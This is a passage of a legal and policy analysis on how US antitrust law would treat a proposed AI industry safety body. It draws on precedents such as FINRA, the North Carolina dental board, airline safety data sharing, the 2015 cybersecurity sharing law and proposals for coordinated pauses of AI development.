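The investors replied that the SEC itself disapproved of the practices, so there was no conflict. The Court still saw one, because the forbidden conduct was hard to tell apart from joint work that the SEC allowed and markets needed. Different judges and juries might classify the same conduct differently, and banks would then avoid lawful cooperation too. The Court also saw less need for an antitrust suit, since the SEC enforced its own rules and had to consider competition when it wrote them, and investors could sue under securities law.

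SAFA fails the first test because no statute gives an agency power to supervise it. Under the reported plan, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have no authority over SAFA's rules. Even the joint body proposed in the White House's abandoned executive order would probably have lacked FINRA's protection, since implied immunity depends on an Act of Congress and a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by order.

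The founders can safely copy some of FINRA's structure, such as a board with more public members than industry ones, but copying its power to punish would be much riskier. If SAFA expelled a developer and its members then refused to do business with that company, their legal position would be closer to the Exchange's in *Silver* than to the banks' in *Credit Suisse*.

### Dentists who regulated their competitors

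The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) shows that even an official title may not protect market participants from antitrust law when they regulate their own market. North Carolina law made the board a state agency but reserved six of its eight seats for practising dentists elected by other dentists.

Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 people who were not dentists were offering the same service for less, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering these competitors and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, although the law did not say that whitening counted as dentistry. The board also suggested that malls consider evicting whitening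 kiosks, and the competitors left the market.

The FTC decided that the board had unreasonably restrained trade. It rejected the board's safety argument because a good deal of evidence suggested that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board then relied on state-action immunity, which protects restraints on competition that a state has adopted as its own policy. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to apply it because practising dentists controlled the board and nobody in the state government had supervised its campaign.

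The Court said such supervision requires an official who does not compete in the market to review the substance of a decision, not only the procedure, and to have the power to veto or change it. The possibility of review is not enough. An independent state commission would have reviewed a formal rule, but the dental board sent letters instead.

This immunity concerns state policy, so SAFA could not claim it unless a state gave it a role. If California required developers to pass SAFA's tests before selling a model there, SAFA would still need a state official who examined the tests and could reject them. It might need this supervision even if most of its directors were independent, because the Court has also required active supervision of private trade associations to which states delegate regulatory power.

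### What airlines share

Airlines pool their safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched with the industry in 2007. They contribute flight recorder readings and reports in which pilots and other employees describe mistakes and near misses. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and analyses them under the direction of a board of government and industry representatives. Participants see combined results, and airlines can compare their own record with the average but cannot look up a particular rival's.

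This helps because a single airline may see too few near misses to recognise a pattern. Suppose five airlines each have two ground-proximity warnings a year on the approach to the same airport. Each airline might blame its pilots for two isolated errors, but ten warnings at one airport suggest that the approach route needs to change.

The legal protections mainly encourage people to report honestly. FAA rules limit the release of information that airlines submit voluntarily, and generally keep the agency from using routine flight data to punish them, except for crimes and deliberate violations. The programme has no special antitrust exemption, but it carries little antitrust risk because the data concern flying, not fares or future routes, and because an outside organisation removes the names before anyone sees the results. Lehane's example therefore suits SAFA's planned rules on reporting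 incidents.

SAFA would have two difficulties that the airlines do not. The FAA takes part in the airlines' programme, whereas SAFA would have no government oversight. Anonymity is also much harder with only a few companies. When dozens of airlines contribute, removing a name conceals a good deal. If only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic report incidents, each company knows that any report it didn't submit came from one of two rivals, and a technical detail might identify which one.

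Airlines can get antitrust immunity for purposes other than safety. The Transportation Department can exempt agreements between US and foreign airlines on international routes if it finds that the public interest requires it. In 1993 it granted Northwest and KLM an exemption that let them set fares and schedules almost as one airline. Because this exemption is a waiver that an agency granted under a statute, it cannot support the claim that competitors need no waiver.

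Without immunity, a department's approval offers far less protection. In January 2021 the Transportation Department ended its review of an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue in New York and Boston after the airlines made commitments. The Justice Department sued later that year, and in 2023 a federal judge ruled that the alliance violated Section 1.

A 2003 law also lets the Transportation Secretary ask airlines to meet about reducing flights at badly congested airports. The FAA chairs the meeting, and each airline offers its cuts to the FAA rather than to its competitors. This gives airlines a precedent for reducing output to solve a public problem, but it depends on a statute and on a government official chairing the meeting.

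### The cybersecurity guidance of 2014

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement for companies that feared antitrust trouble if they warned one another about hackers. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and that they would judge it under the rule of reason.

The agencies' argument depended on the kind of information involved. A company that shares the internet address an attack came from, or a fragment of malicious code, helps rivals defend their networks without revealing what it will charge next year. The agencies relied partly on a letter the Justice Department had sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted to help energy companies exchange such information. The participants had promised not to share prices or other competitively sensitive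 information, and not to recommend for or against particular suppliers.

Yildirim reported the view that AI safety coordination can fit within this guidance and that Congress has no reason to amend antitrust law, linking to a post by Alvaro Bedoya, a Democrat who served on the FTC until 2025. The argument is persuasive for technical warnings. If Anthropic discovers a sequence of prompts that defeats a model's safeguards, telling OpenAI is much like sharing a piece of malicious code. A report that an unreleased model failed a safety test in March is different, because it also reveals that a product exists and may be late.

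The guidance does not cover deciding who may audit a model. The energy companies in the 2000 letter avoided recommending suppliers, whereas SAFA would set the qualifications of the auditors that developers hire. Courts and private plaintiffs can also disagree with a policy statement, as they can with a business review letter. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) was still referring clients to the agencies' statement in October 2025. However, the agencies had withdrawn the broader guidelines on competitor collaboration that the statement drew on in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, as Felstead recounts.

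### The exemption that followed in 2015

Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information less than two years after the agencies said that ordinary law already allowed it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects private companies that exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or that help one another deal with a threat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, Congress acted after discussing the need for such a framework with stakeholders.

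The history supports both sides of the waiver debate. In 2014 the agencies thought sharing was already lawful, and Lehane takes the same view of AI safety. But Congress still saw a reason to provide legal certainty, which is closer to Amodei's position.

The exemption is narrow. The Act does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition. The exemption covers only threats to information systems and the data in them. A technique for stealing a model's weights would probably qualify as a threat indicator, and a report of an AI agent breaking into another company's network might too. A finding that a model can help someone design a pathogen would probably not, because the danger is to people rather than computer systems. Felstead saw some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between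 labs, but thought Congress should add explicit language on AI. Several bills in Congress use the 2015 Act as a model.

The Act is in force as of 6 December 2026 but expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on 3 February, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this extension was retroactive to the first lapse, so it should protect companies that shared information during the gaps.

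A stopgap funding law later moved the deadline to 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. He wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech. Congress may well attach another short extension to the next funding bill. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) expected that bill to be a stopgap lasting until February or March.

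These lapses provide some evidence of how much the exemption matters. Michael Daniel, who leads an association through which companies share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. SAFA's position is closer to that of these new organisations, because it would have to persuade companies to join, while established groups already have members, lawyers and habits.

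### What the labs already share

AI companies also have an information-sharing agreement of their own. The members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed it in March 2025, and it covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders cannot tell how the companies keep product plans out of it.

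The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety. Felstead suggested that they may have left out unreleased models for fear that sharing them would attract regulators. SAFA is supposed to support tests before release, so it would have to handle information about unreleased models. An outside tester that reports only to the developer would reduce the problem.

By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). One way to copy a model is adversarial distillation, in which a competitor sends it large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The three companies may recognise suspicious patterns more easily if they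 compare what they have seen.

A Supreme Court case about cement suggests that Google can warn Anthropic about a suspicious account with less antitrust risk than if the two agreed to ban its owner. Builders used to order cement from several manufacturers for the same job, at a guaranteed price, and then take far more than the job required if the market price rose. The manufacturers shared details of these contracts to expose the practice. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Court held that they could do so to protect themselves from fraud. They had not agreed on how to use the information, and each decided for itself whether to deliver.

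The 2015 Act may not cover all of this cooperation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms of use. Copying a model through stolen passwords is probably a threat under the Act, but paying for ordinary consumer accounts and asking more questions than the terms allow may not be. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should "absolutely" update them for problems such as distillation attacks.

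The labs are willing to share this information without a new exemption, presumably because their lawyers considered the risk acceptable. This is modest evidence for Lehane's view, though no court appears to have reviewed either arrangement. The three companies also have a common commercial interest in stopping anyone from copying their models, but they might be less willing to report their own safety failures to each other.

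### Which of SAFA's functions the precedents reach

| SAFA's reported function | Closest precedent | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for reporting incidents | Airline safety data and cyber threat sharing | Few companies would take part, and reports might reveal unreleased products |
| Supporting or running safety tests | OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models | The two companies tested public models and did not make release depend on the results |
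| Turning commitments into standards | FINRA's rules for brokers | The SEC reviews FINRA's rules |
| Setting auditors' qualifications | FINRA's examinations for people who work as brokers | A statute authorises FINRA to set them, and brokers can appeal to the SEC |
| Deciding which models count as frontier models | FINRA's power to decide which rules apply to which firms | SAFA's founders could influence which rivals fall under the rules, with no agency to check them |

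The precedents most strongly support incident reporting, provided SAFA limits reports to technical facts and keeps commercial details from competitors. They give some support to joint testing, as long as each developer decides for itself what to do with the results.

FINRA is a poor precedent for the other three functions because its protection comes from a statute and supervision that SAFA would not have. Lehane may still be right that SAFA needs no waiver to write standards or set auditors' qualifications. His better argument rests on court decisions about voluntary product standards, such as *Consolidated Metal*.

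## When does a safety standard become an agreement to slow down?

A shared safety test becomes an agreement to slow down when competitors promise one another to hold back a model that fails it. Courts usually judge voluntary product standards under the rule of reason, partly because companies and customers remain free to ignore them. A promise to hold back a model removes that freedom, and a court may treat it as an output restriction, which is ordinarily illegal per se. No public report says that SAFA would coordinate the pace of AI development or delay releases. Its founders could still slow releases without discussing pace if they promised one another to hold back models that failed a test.

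### How a test turns into a delay

Suppose the inspector in the town with three bakeries finds mould in one kitchen. If the owner decides to close for a week to clean it, the bakers have still agreed only on the inspection. If they have promised one another that any bakery that fails will close, the town has less bread that week, but it loses only bread from the mouldy kitchen. If all three have promised to close whenever one fails, customers of the two clean bakeries go without bread too. And if each baker agrees to make no more than 500 loaves a day because tired bakers make mistakes, they have agreed to cap output, even though the reason they give is safety.

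AI developers could make similar agreements. No court has ruled on any of them, so the last column below is a prediction from cases about other products.

| What the developers agree to do | Who decides whether to delay a model | Probable legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same test and publish the results | Each developer | Rule of reason, with little risk |
| Let SAFA certify models that pass | Each developer, under pressure from customers who want the certificate | Rule of reason, with more risk if nobody can sell without the certificate |
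| Release no model that fails | The developers together | Disputed, because it resembles both a product standard and an output restriction |
| Stop similar work whenever any member's model fails | The developers together | High risk of per se treatment |
| Train no larger model before a set date | The developers together | Very likely illegal per se |

Every product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make some products, as the Supreme Court observed in *Allied Tube*, so a court could not condemn a rule merely because it keeps something off the market. It probably matters more whether a developer can end the delay by making its model safer. A developer whose model fails a test for biological dangers can fix the problem and release the model, but under a release timetable it has to wait however safe the model is.

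A test can also delay releases because it takes time. Suppose SAFA could test two models at once, each test took 30 days, and developers submitted six models on the same day. The last two results would arrive after 90 days. That delay would hardly matter if developers could release their models in the meantime, but if they had promised to wait for the results, SAFA's testing capacity would limit how fast its members could release new models.

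### Why courts distrust limits on output

When competitors sell less, customers pay more or go without. A delayed AI model can have the same effect. If a new model would have cut a customer's costs by $20,000 a month, a three-month delay costs that customer $60,000. If the customer won an antitrust suit over the delay, the court would triple that amount and award $180,000 in damages.

Lawyers usually cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984) on this point, a case about the college sports association's cap on televised football games. Under the plan for 1982 to 1985, no college could appear on television more than six times in two years. When some colleges negotiated a better deal with another network, the association threatened to punish them in other sports as well. The trial judge found that colleges acting freely would have sold many more games,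 and that the cap raised the price the networks paid.

The Court did not apply the per se rule, because a league needs common rules, but the association still lost. The association argued that the cap protected ticket sales, but the Court would not let it shield live games from competition with televised ones. Its long service to college sport did not save the cap either, since "good motives will not validate an otherwise anticompetitive practice".

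AI developers would have trouble using the football exception because OpenAI can release a model without Google's help, whereas a football team needs an opponent. The companies could argue that a trustworthy safety certificate requires common rules, as a league does. That is a good reason to agree on a test, but a weaker reason to agree on when to release models.

In his 2025 paper, Felstead read the case as also allowing courts to decline the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of agreement. The opinion gives this reading limited support. In a footnote, the Court accepted that inexperience is a reason for caution about extending per se rules. But it added that limits on price and output are usually harmful enough to condemn without studying the industry, and that inexperience was not why it had declined to apply the per se rule to the association. A lawyer for the AI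 companies could argue that a safety pause is a new type of agreement, but could not count on winning on that argument.

### Four ways to pause

The most detailed proposal for a joint pause comes from the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who published *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023. It works in five steps:

1. Testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and does not publish related research.
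3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and put precautions in place.
5. The developers resume work once their models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each. The lowest-risk version is voluntary pausing, in which only public pressure pushes developers to stop. They promise nothing, so there is no agreement and Section 1 does not apply.

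Voluntary pausing may not work. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) gives the example of a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

A pausing agreement is a contract in which developers promise one another to hire an outside tester, report failures and stop certain work until the danger has passed. Felstead saw a considerable risk that a court would treat this as an output restriction and condemn it per se. The promise covers research as well as sales, and a developer whose own model passed every test might have to stop because a rival's model failed.

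With a mutual auditor, the developers each sign a separate contract with the same auditor and none with one another. Each promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure in its own model or another developer's. Felstead considered this more defensible, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. Such an auditor might count as a standards body under the 2004 Act, though the Act would not give the developers the same protection. He warned that the promises could still work like a joint restraint, because one company's failure would stop another company's work.

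A court could find an agreement among the developers even if each signed a separate contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had joined a common plan, because each knew that the scheme depended on the others and took part anyway. AI developers that signed matching contracts with one auditor, each expecting the rest to sign, would be in a similar position.

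The last version is a legal requirement to pause. Felstead thought that developers could comply with one without violating antitrust law.

OpenAI has already made a commitment that could lead from a voluntary pause to an agreement with a rival. Its charter, as Felstead quoted it, promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and assist it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to assist, and the charter expects them to work out the details "in case-by-case agreements". Felstead thought this might become an illegal output restriction, although the conditions are so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on the commitment.

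### The features that make a pause work also prove it exists

Felstead wrote his June article after Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic explained that a credible pause needs rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Each lab must also be able to check that the others have stopped.

The commitments, notices, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective also help prove that the companies made an agreement and what its terms were. Felstead called this problem the real quagmire. A plaintiff normally has to infer from fragmentary evidence whether competitors had a deal, but here the plaintiff could read the contract, the inspection reports and the list of penalties.

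Sellers who fix prices need the same tools, since each of them profits by cheating while the others keep to the agreement. The trial judge in the football case called the sports association a "classic cartel" partly because it had "mechanisms for punishing cartel members who seek to stray". A court could tell a safety pause from a cartel by its purpose and what triggers it, but perhaps not by how it works. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a scholarly article on self-regulation, treats antitrust as the central legal limit on industry bodies that enforce their rules through membership, certification and access to the market.

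The companies could loosen the pause to lower the legal risk, but then it would do less for safety. Felstead doubted that a company's chief lawyer would accept years of litigation over a strict pause, even with a fair chance of winning.

### Is safety a defence?

Safety alone is not a defence to an agreement that suppresses competition. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers working on projects such as bridges, factories and office buildings. Its code of ethics forbade them to give a client price information that would allow comparison with other engineers before the client had chosen one. An engineer had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices.

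The society argued that engineers competing on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The trial judge never determined whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that he did not need to. Congress had decided in favour of competition, so arguing that competition itself was too dangerous was "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court pointed out that badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the Act. An industry that believes it needs different treatment has to ask Congress for it.

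The ruling still let people act on safety concerns. A client could choose a more expensive engineer, and an engineer could independently refuse to quote a price before understanding the job. The society could also ask for permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In a footnote, the Court noted that judges had upheld safety-related restrictions on marketing when the restrictions did not harm competition and reasonably served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or avoiding liability. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed that the bidding ban was too broad but did not want to rule out every professional rule that reduced competition.

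The engineering society's ban on bidding set no standard for the quality of engineers' work. The society hoped that less price competition would lead to safer buildings. A rule that a bridge must pass a load test before it opens addresses the danger directly and doesn't restrict what engineers charge. An AI standard that blocks a model because it helps users make a pathogen is closer to the load test. An agreement to slow all development to ease commercial pressure is closer to the bidding ban, because its benefit depends on companies competing less.

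The U.S. Supreme Court's *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) shows that a safety argument may fail even when the per se rule does not apply. Dental insurers wanted X-rays to check whether expensive treatments were necessary. A group of fewer than 100 dentists forbade its members to send them. The group included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two thirds of the dentists around Lafayette, so insurers there could not get the X-rays.

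The dentists said insurers might misread an X-ray and refuse to pay for treatment a patient needed, though one of the group's founders had earlier told colleagues, "The name of the game is money." The Court applied the rule of reason and unanimously ruled against them. Patients and insurers wanted a service, and the dentists had no right to decide jointly that their customers did not need it. They also had not shown that the insurers' reviews had harmed any patient.

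AI developers may have stronger evidence than the dentists, such as a test in which a model gave detailed help with a weapon, and the Court did not say that quality of care could never justify a restraint. But the developers would be withholding a product that customers want, much as the dentists withheld a service. They also could not defend themselves by arguing that they were only preventing something illegal. The dentists claimed that Indiana law barred insurers' staff from evaluating X-rays, and the Court answered that competitors may not collude to stop a practice merely because it is unlawful.

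The biggest obstacle for the developers may be that many of the benefits of a pause, such as avoiding a pandemic, would go to people who buy nothing from them. The rule of reason counts benefits to competition, and these people are outside the market for AI models. Felstead saw some merit in the argument that catastrophic risks to outsiders make AI different in kind, and thought a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that only a failed test could trigger. He did not cite a case in which a court had accepted this.

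### Could engineers agree not to build unsafe AI?

O'Keefe (2021) makes the main argument on the other side in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*. He proposed that AI engineers could adopt a professional code forbidding its members to build unsafe AI, as doctors have codes against unscientific treatment. The Supreme Court has suggested that some rules of the learned professions should be judged more leniently than agreements among ordinary businesses. O'Keefe drew three conditions for avoiding the per se rule from the Court's decisions: a professional body must issue the code, the code must not directly affect price or the level of output, and it must address a market failure, such as clients knowing less than the professionals.

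O'Keefe argued that the proposed code could plausibly meet all three conditions. The Supreme Court has called engineering a learned profession, banning a defective product does not set the quantity of good ones, and AI engineers know more than their clients about whether a system is safe. The engineers' society that lost its antitrust case in 1978 still has a code that puts public safety first. Its ethics board has applied that code to software, deciding that an engineer could not write a program that understated pollution from power generators. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust suit against a safety rule of this kind.

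His claim is modest. He did not predict that such a code would survive the rule of reason, only that there was a reasonable argument for applying that rule. The argument would be harder to make for SAFA:

- Its founders are companies, and nothing suggests that SAFA would be an association of individual engineers. AI engineers also need no licence and have no body that has long disciplined them.
- O’Keefe acknowledged in a footnote that refusing to make a product restrains output in some sense, but thought the usual worry was about producers profiting from higher prices. Developers could profit from a pause, since their existing models would face less competition from new ones.
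- The market failure has to harm customers. O’Keefe himself said that danger to the wider public does not count. If the problem is that customers cannot judge a model's safety, publishing the test results might solve it without holding the model back.
- He suggested that the engineers arguably have no financial interest in the agreement. This is doubtful for employees who own shares in the companies that would pause.

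The medical profession, despite its long tradition of self-regulation, also lost in O'Keefe's best precedent. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), a federal appeals court declined to apply the per se rule to an ethical code that kept doctors from working with chiropractors. The doctors could defend the boycott by proving that their main motive was a reasonable concern for scientific patient care and that they had no less restrictive way to act on it. After a new trial, a judge found in 1987 that the association had failed to prove this and had violated Section 1, and the appeals court agreed in 1990.

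O'Keefe's argument therefore offers some support for an independent professional code against specific dangers, but little for three companies that want to agree on how fast to develop AI.

### The carmakers accused of delaying pollution controls

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in federal court in Los Angeles. The carmakers had been researching pollution controls together since 1953 and had agreed in 1955 to share their patents for free. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government alleged that this cooperation hid a conspiracy to keep any of them from seeking an advantage by introducing cleaner cars first.

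Starting with the 1961 model year, the companies fitted new cars in California with a fairly simple device that sends escaping fumes back into the engine. They allegedly agreed to delay it in the rest of the country until 1963. The complaint also alleged that in early 1964 the companies agreed to tell California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June, the state approved four devices from independent suppliers, which triggered a legal requirement to install exhaust controls on 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own technology.

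The companies settled before trial in September 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the settlement the next month over the objections of local governments that wanted the evidence made public. The settlement required the carmakers to end any agreement to delay pollution controls, stop exchanging confidential information about those controls, and license the relevant patents to outsiders for free. Farmers later sought damages for crops harmed by smog, but a federal appeals court held in 1973 that they were too far removed from the affected market to sue under antitrust law.

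Because the companies settled, the case set no precedent on whether they had broken the law. Their alleged conduct was also nearly the reverse of an AI pause, since the carmakers allegedly held back a safety improvement and kept selling the dangerous product. But the case shows how joint safety work can remove a company's reason to be first with an improvement. If SAFA's members agreed to adopt a new safeguard on the same date, or not to advertise that they exceeded the standard, they would repeat what the government objected to in 1969. A minimum standard that any developer may exceed avoids this problem.

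The European Commission ruled against similar conduct in 2021, fining Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement.

### The carmakers that accepted stricter limits

Fifty years after the smog case, the Justice Department investigated carmakers over a promise to cut emissions. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California's air regulator to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars by 3.7 per cent a year from the 2022 to the 2026 models. The first Trump administration wanted to freeze federal standards at their 2020 level and take away California's power to set its own.

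In late August the department's Antitrust Division wrote to the four companies to ask whether they had made an illegal agreement. Makan Delrahim, who led the division, argued publicly that good aims do not excuse collusion. If the four had agreed among themselves which cars to offer, customers might have had fewer choices or paid more. But the companies had a good answer, because California had negotiated the terms and each company could say it had made its promise to a government, not to its competitors. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine might also have protected their joint talks with the regulator.

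The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case or publishing its reasons. That June, John Elias, a career lawyer in the antitrust division, told Congress that the division's leaders had ordered the investigation the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. Delrahim denied that politics had influenced him. In August, California signed separate final agreements with the four companies and with Volvo.

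The inquiry did not establish that companies may jointly accept stricter safety limits, since no court considered the question. It does suggest that separate agreements with a public authority are legally safer than promises between competitors, but no such authority would be a party to the agreement between SAFA's founders. The inquiry also shows that enforcement depends heavily on who is in office. Even an administration that tolerates a safety agreement may investigate it after a policy dispute, and the companies will have to pay their lawyers even if the case fails.

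### Would SAFA set the pace?

None of SAFA's reported functions concerns the pace of development, and 李 mentions Amodei's call for a slower pace only as background to the plan. The nearest thing to a link is in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026), which reported that leading AI companies wanted both industry-led standards and more coordination on the pace of development. That report was published on 2 September, three weeks before SAFA's name became public, and does not show that one body would handle both.

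The silence is only moderate evidence, because the founders have published no rules and may change the plan. Axios noted that in Hassabis's original proposal, voluntary reviews could later become mandatory. If the three companies required one another to pass the tests before release, and no law required it, they would have a pausing agreement, even if they called it a safety standard.

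## How would a court judge SAFA's planned functions?

A court would probably accept most of SAFA's reported functions as ordinary standards work, provided that developers and their customers could ignore the results. Punishing companies that break the rules carries the most risk, followed by deciding who may audit a model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell enough of the most capable models between them that a court would take a claim of exclusion seriously, even though probably none of them has a monopoly on its own.

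A plaintiff can challenge the functions together. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), the Supreme Court told lower courts to judge a conspiracy as a whole rather than part by part. A threshold, a test and a list of approved auditors may each look harmless, but together they restrict access to the market if every developer above the threshold must hire an approved auditor and pass the test to keep its customers.

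### Function by function

| Function | Likely claim | What would strengthen the claim | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining a frontier model | The founders drew the line to burden rivals | They knew which rivals it would catch | Tie the line to a specific danger and let independent members set it |
| Testing before release | Testing exposes rivals' plans or delays their products | Founders' staff see rivals' unreleased models | Outside testers report only to the developer |
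| Incident reporting | Competitors exchange sensitive information | Reports reveal release dates, customers or costs | A neutral office removes commercial details |
| Fixing common commitments | The companies agreed to compete less | A commitment sets a ceiling or a shared date | Set a minimum that any company may exceed |
| Accrediting auditors | Members boycott some auditors or fix their fees | Members promise to hire only approved auditors | Publish the criteria and leave members free to hire anyone |
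| Punishing breaches | Members boycott the offender | Members stop doing business with it | Publish the breach and withdraw the certificate |

A court would look at how the founders chose a threshold and what it triggers, because a threshold alone restrains nobody. 李 reported that SAFA would write the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment. Suppose the founders' models score between 85 and 90 on such a benchmark and their closest challenger scores 72. A threshold of 70 is easy to defend if models above 70 begin to give useful help with pathogens, but hard to defend if the founders' emails show that they chose it to cover the challenger. A rule covering the five most capable models would be worse, because it would always include the founders' nearest rivals, however safe everyone's models became.

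Testing gives the tester an early look at what a company is about to sell, so a start-up could have a grievance even if its model passed. If Google employees on loan to SAFA examined the model 30 days before launch, Google could use the time to cut its prices or bring forward its own release.

Incident reports raise a similar problem. Courts have been strict about competitors exchanging price information. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes with about 90 per cent of sales in the Southeast had told one another, on request, what they last charged a customer. They had not agreed on a price, but the Supreme Court still found a violation. Until 2023, the federal agencies normally treated a survey of health care prices or wages as safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined at least five providers, none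 with more than a quarter of the total. Three AI companies could not meet that test, and a three-month-old warning about a dangerous flaw would be nearly useless. SAFA would therefore have to limit what the reports contain. It could send out a description of the flaw the same day if it omitted the customer, the launch date and the cost of the repair.

Common commitments are least risky when they only explain promises that companies have already made. Six companies signed the White House accord in September, and a plaintiff would struggle to blame SAFA for conduct each had already committed to. The risk rises once SAFA adds to those promises, such as by setting a shared date for introducing a safeguard.

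Auditors sell in a separate market, where the AI companies are the buyers. The three founders may account for a much larger share of frontier-model audit purchases than of AI service sales overall, so an auditor they all refused to hire might have almost no other customers. Antitrust law also bars buyers from agreeing on what to pay. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court let beet farmers sue over an alleged agreement among three sugar refiners to pay farmers on the same basis. If SAFA published a standard audit fee to keep costs down for small developers, it would risk the same claim.

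The main precedent on punishment is a 1941 Supreme Court decision against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members sold original dress designs and refused to supply shops that also sold copies. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, held hearings and fined members who broke its rules. The Court condemned the scheme and called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals. It held that the scheme would not be justified even if copying was itself illegal.

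Whatever powers SAFA gets, Google's membership raises a concern because Google also rents computing power to other AI developers. If SAFA expelled a developer and the remaining members agreed to stop renting it computing power, that developer would be in much the same position as a burner maker whose customers cannot get gas. A safer method would use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which also forbids deceptive practices. Each company could publish its own safety commitments, and the FTC could sue one that misled customers by breaking them, so competitors would not have to punish each other.

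### Are the three companies dominant?

"Dominant" is mainly a term of European law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position and can treat several companies as dominant together. The nearest American term is monopoly power. In a 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 per cent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful, and that 33 per cent was certainly too little. Courts still treat shares roughly this way, though they also ask how easily new competitors can enter the market.

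A court has to define the market before it can interpret a company's share of it. Economists usually start with a narrow group of products and ask whether a single company selling all of them could profitably raise the price by about 5 per cent. Suppose the company has 1,000 customers who each pay $100 a month and cost $40 a month to serve, so it earns $60,000 a month. At $105 it would earn $65 from each customer who stayed, so it would earn less than before if 77 or more left. Those customers must be switching to something, so the economists would add the closest substitute to the group and repeat the test.

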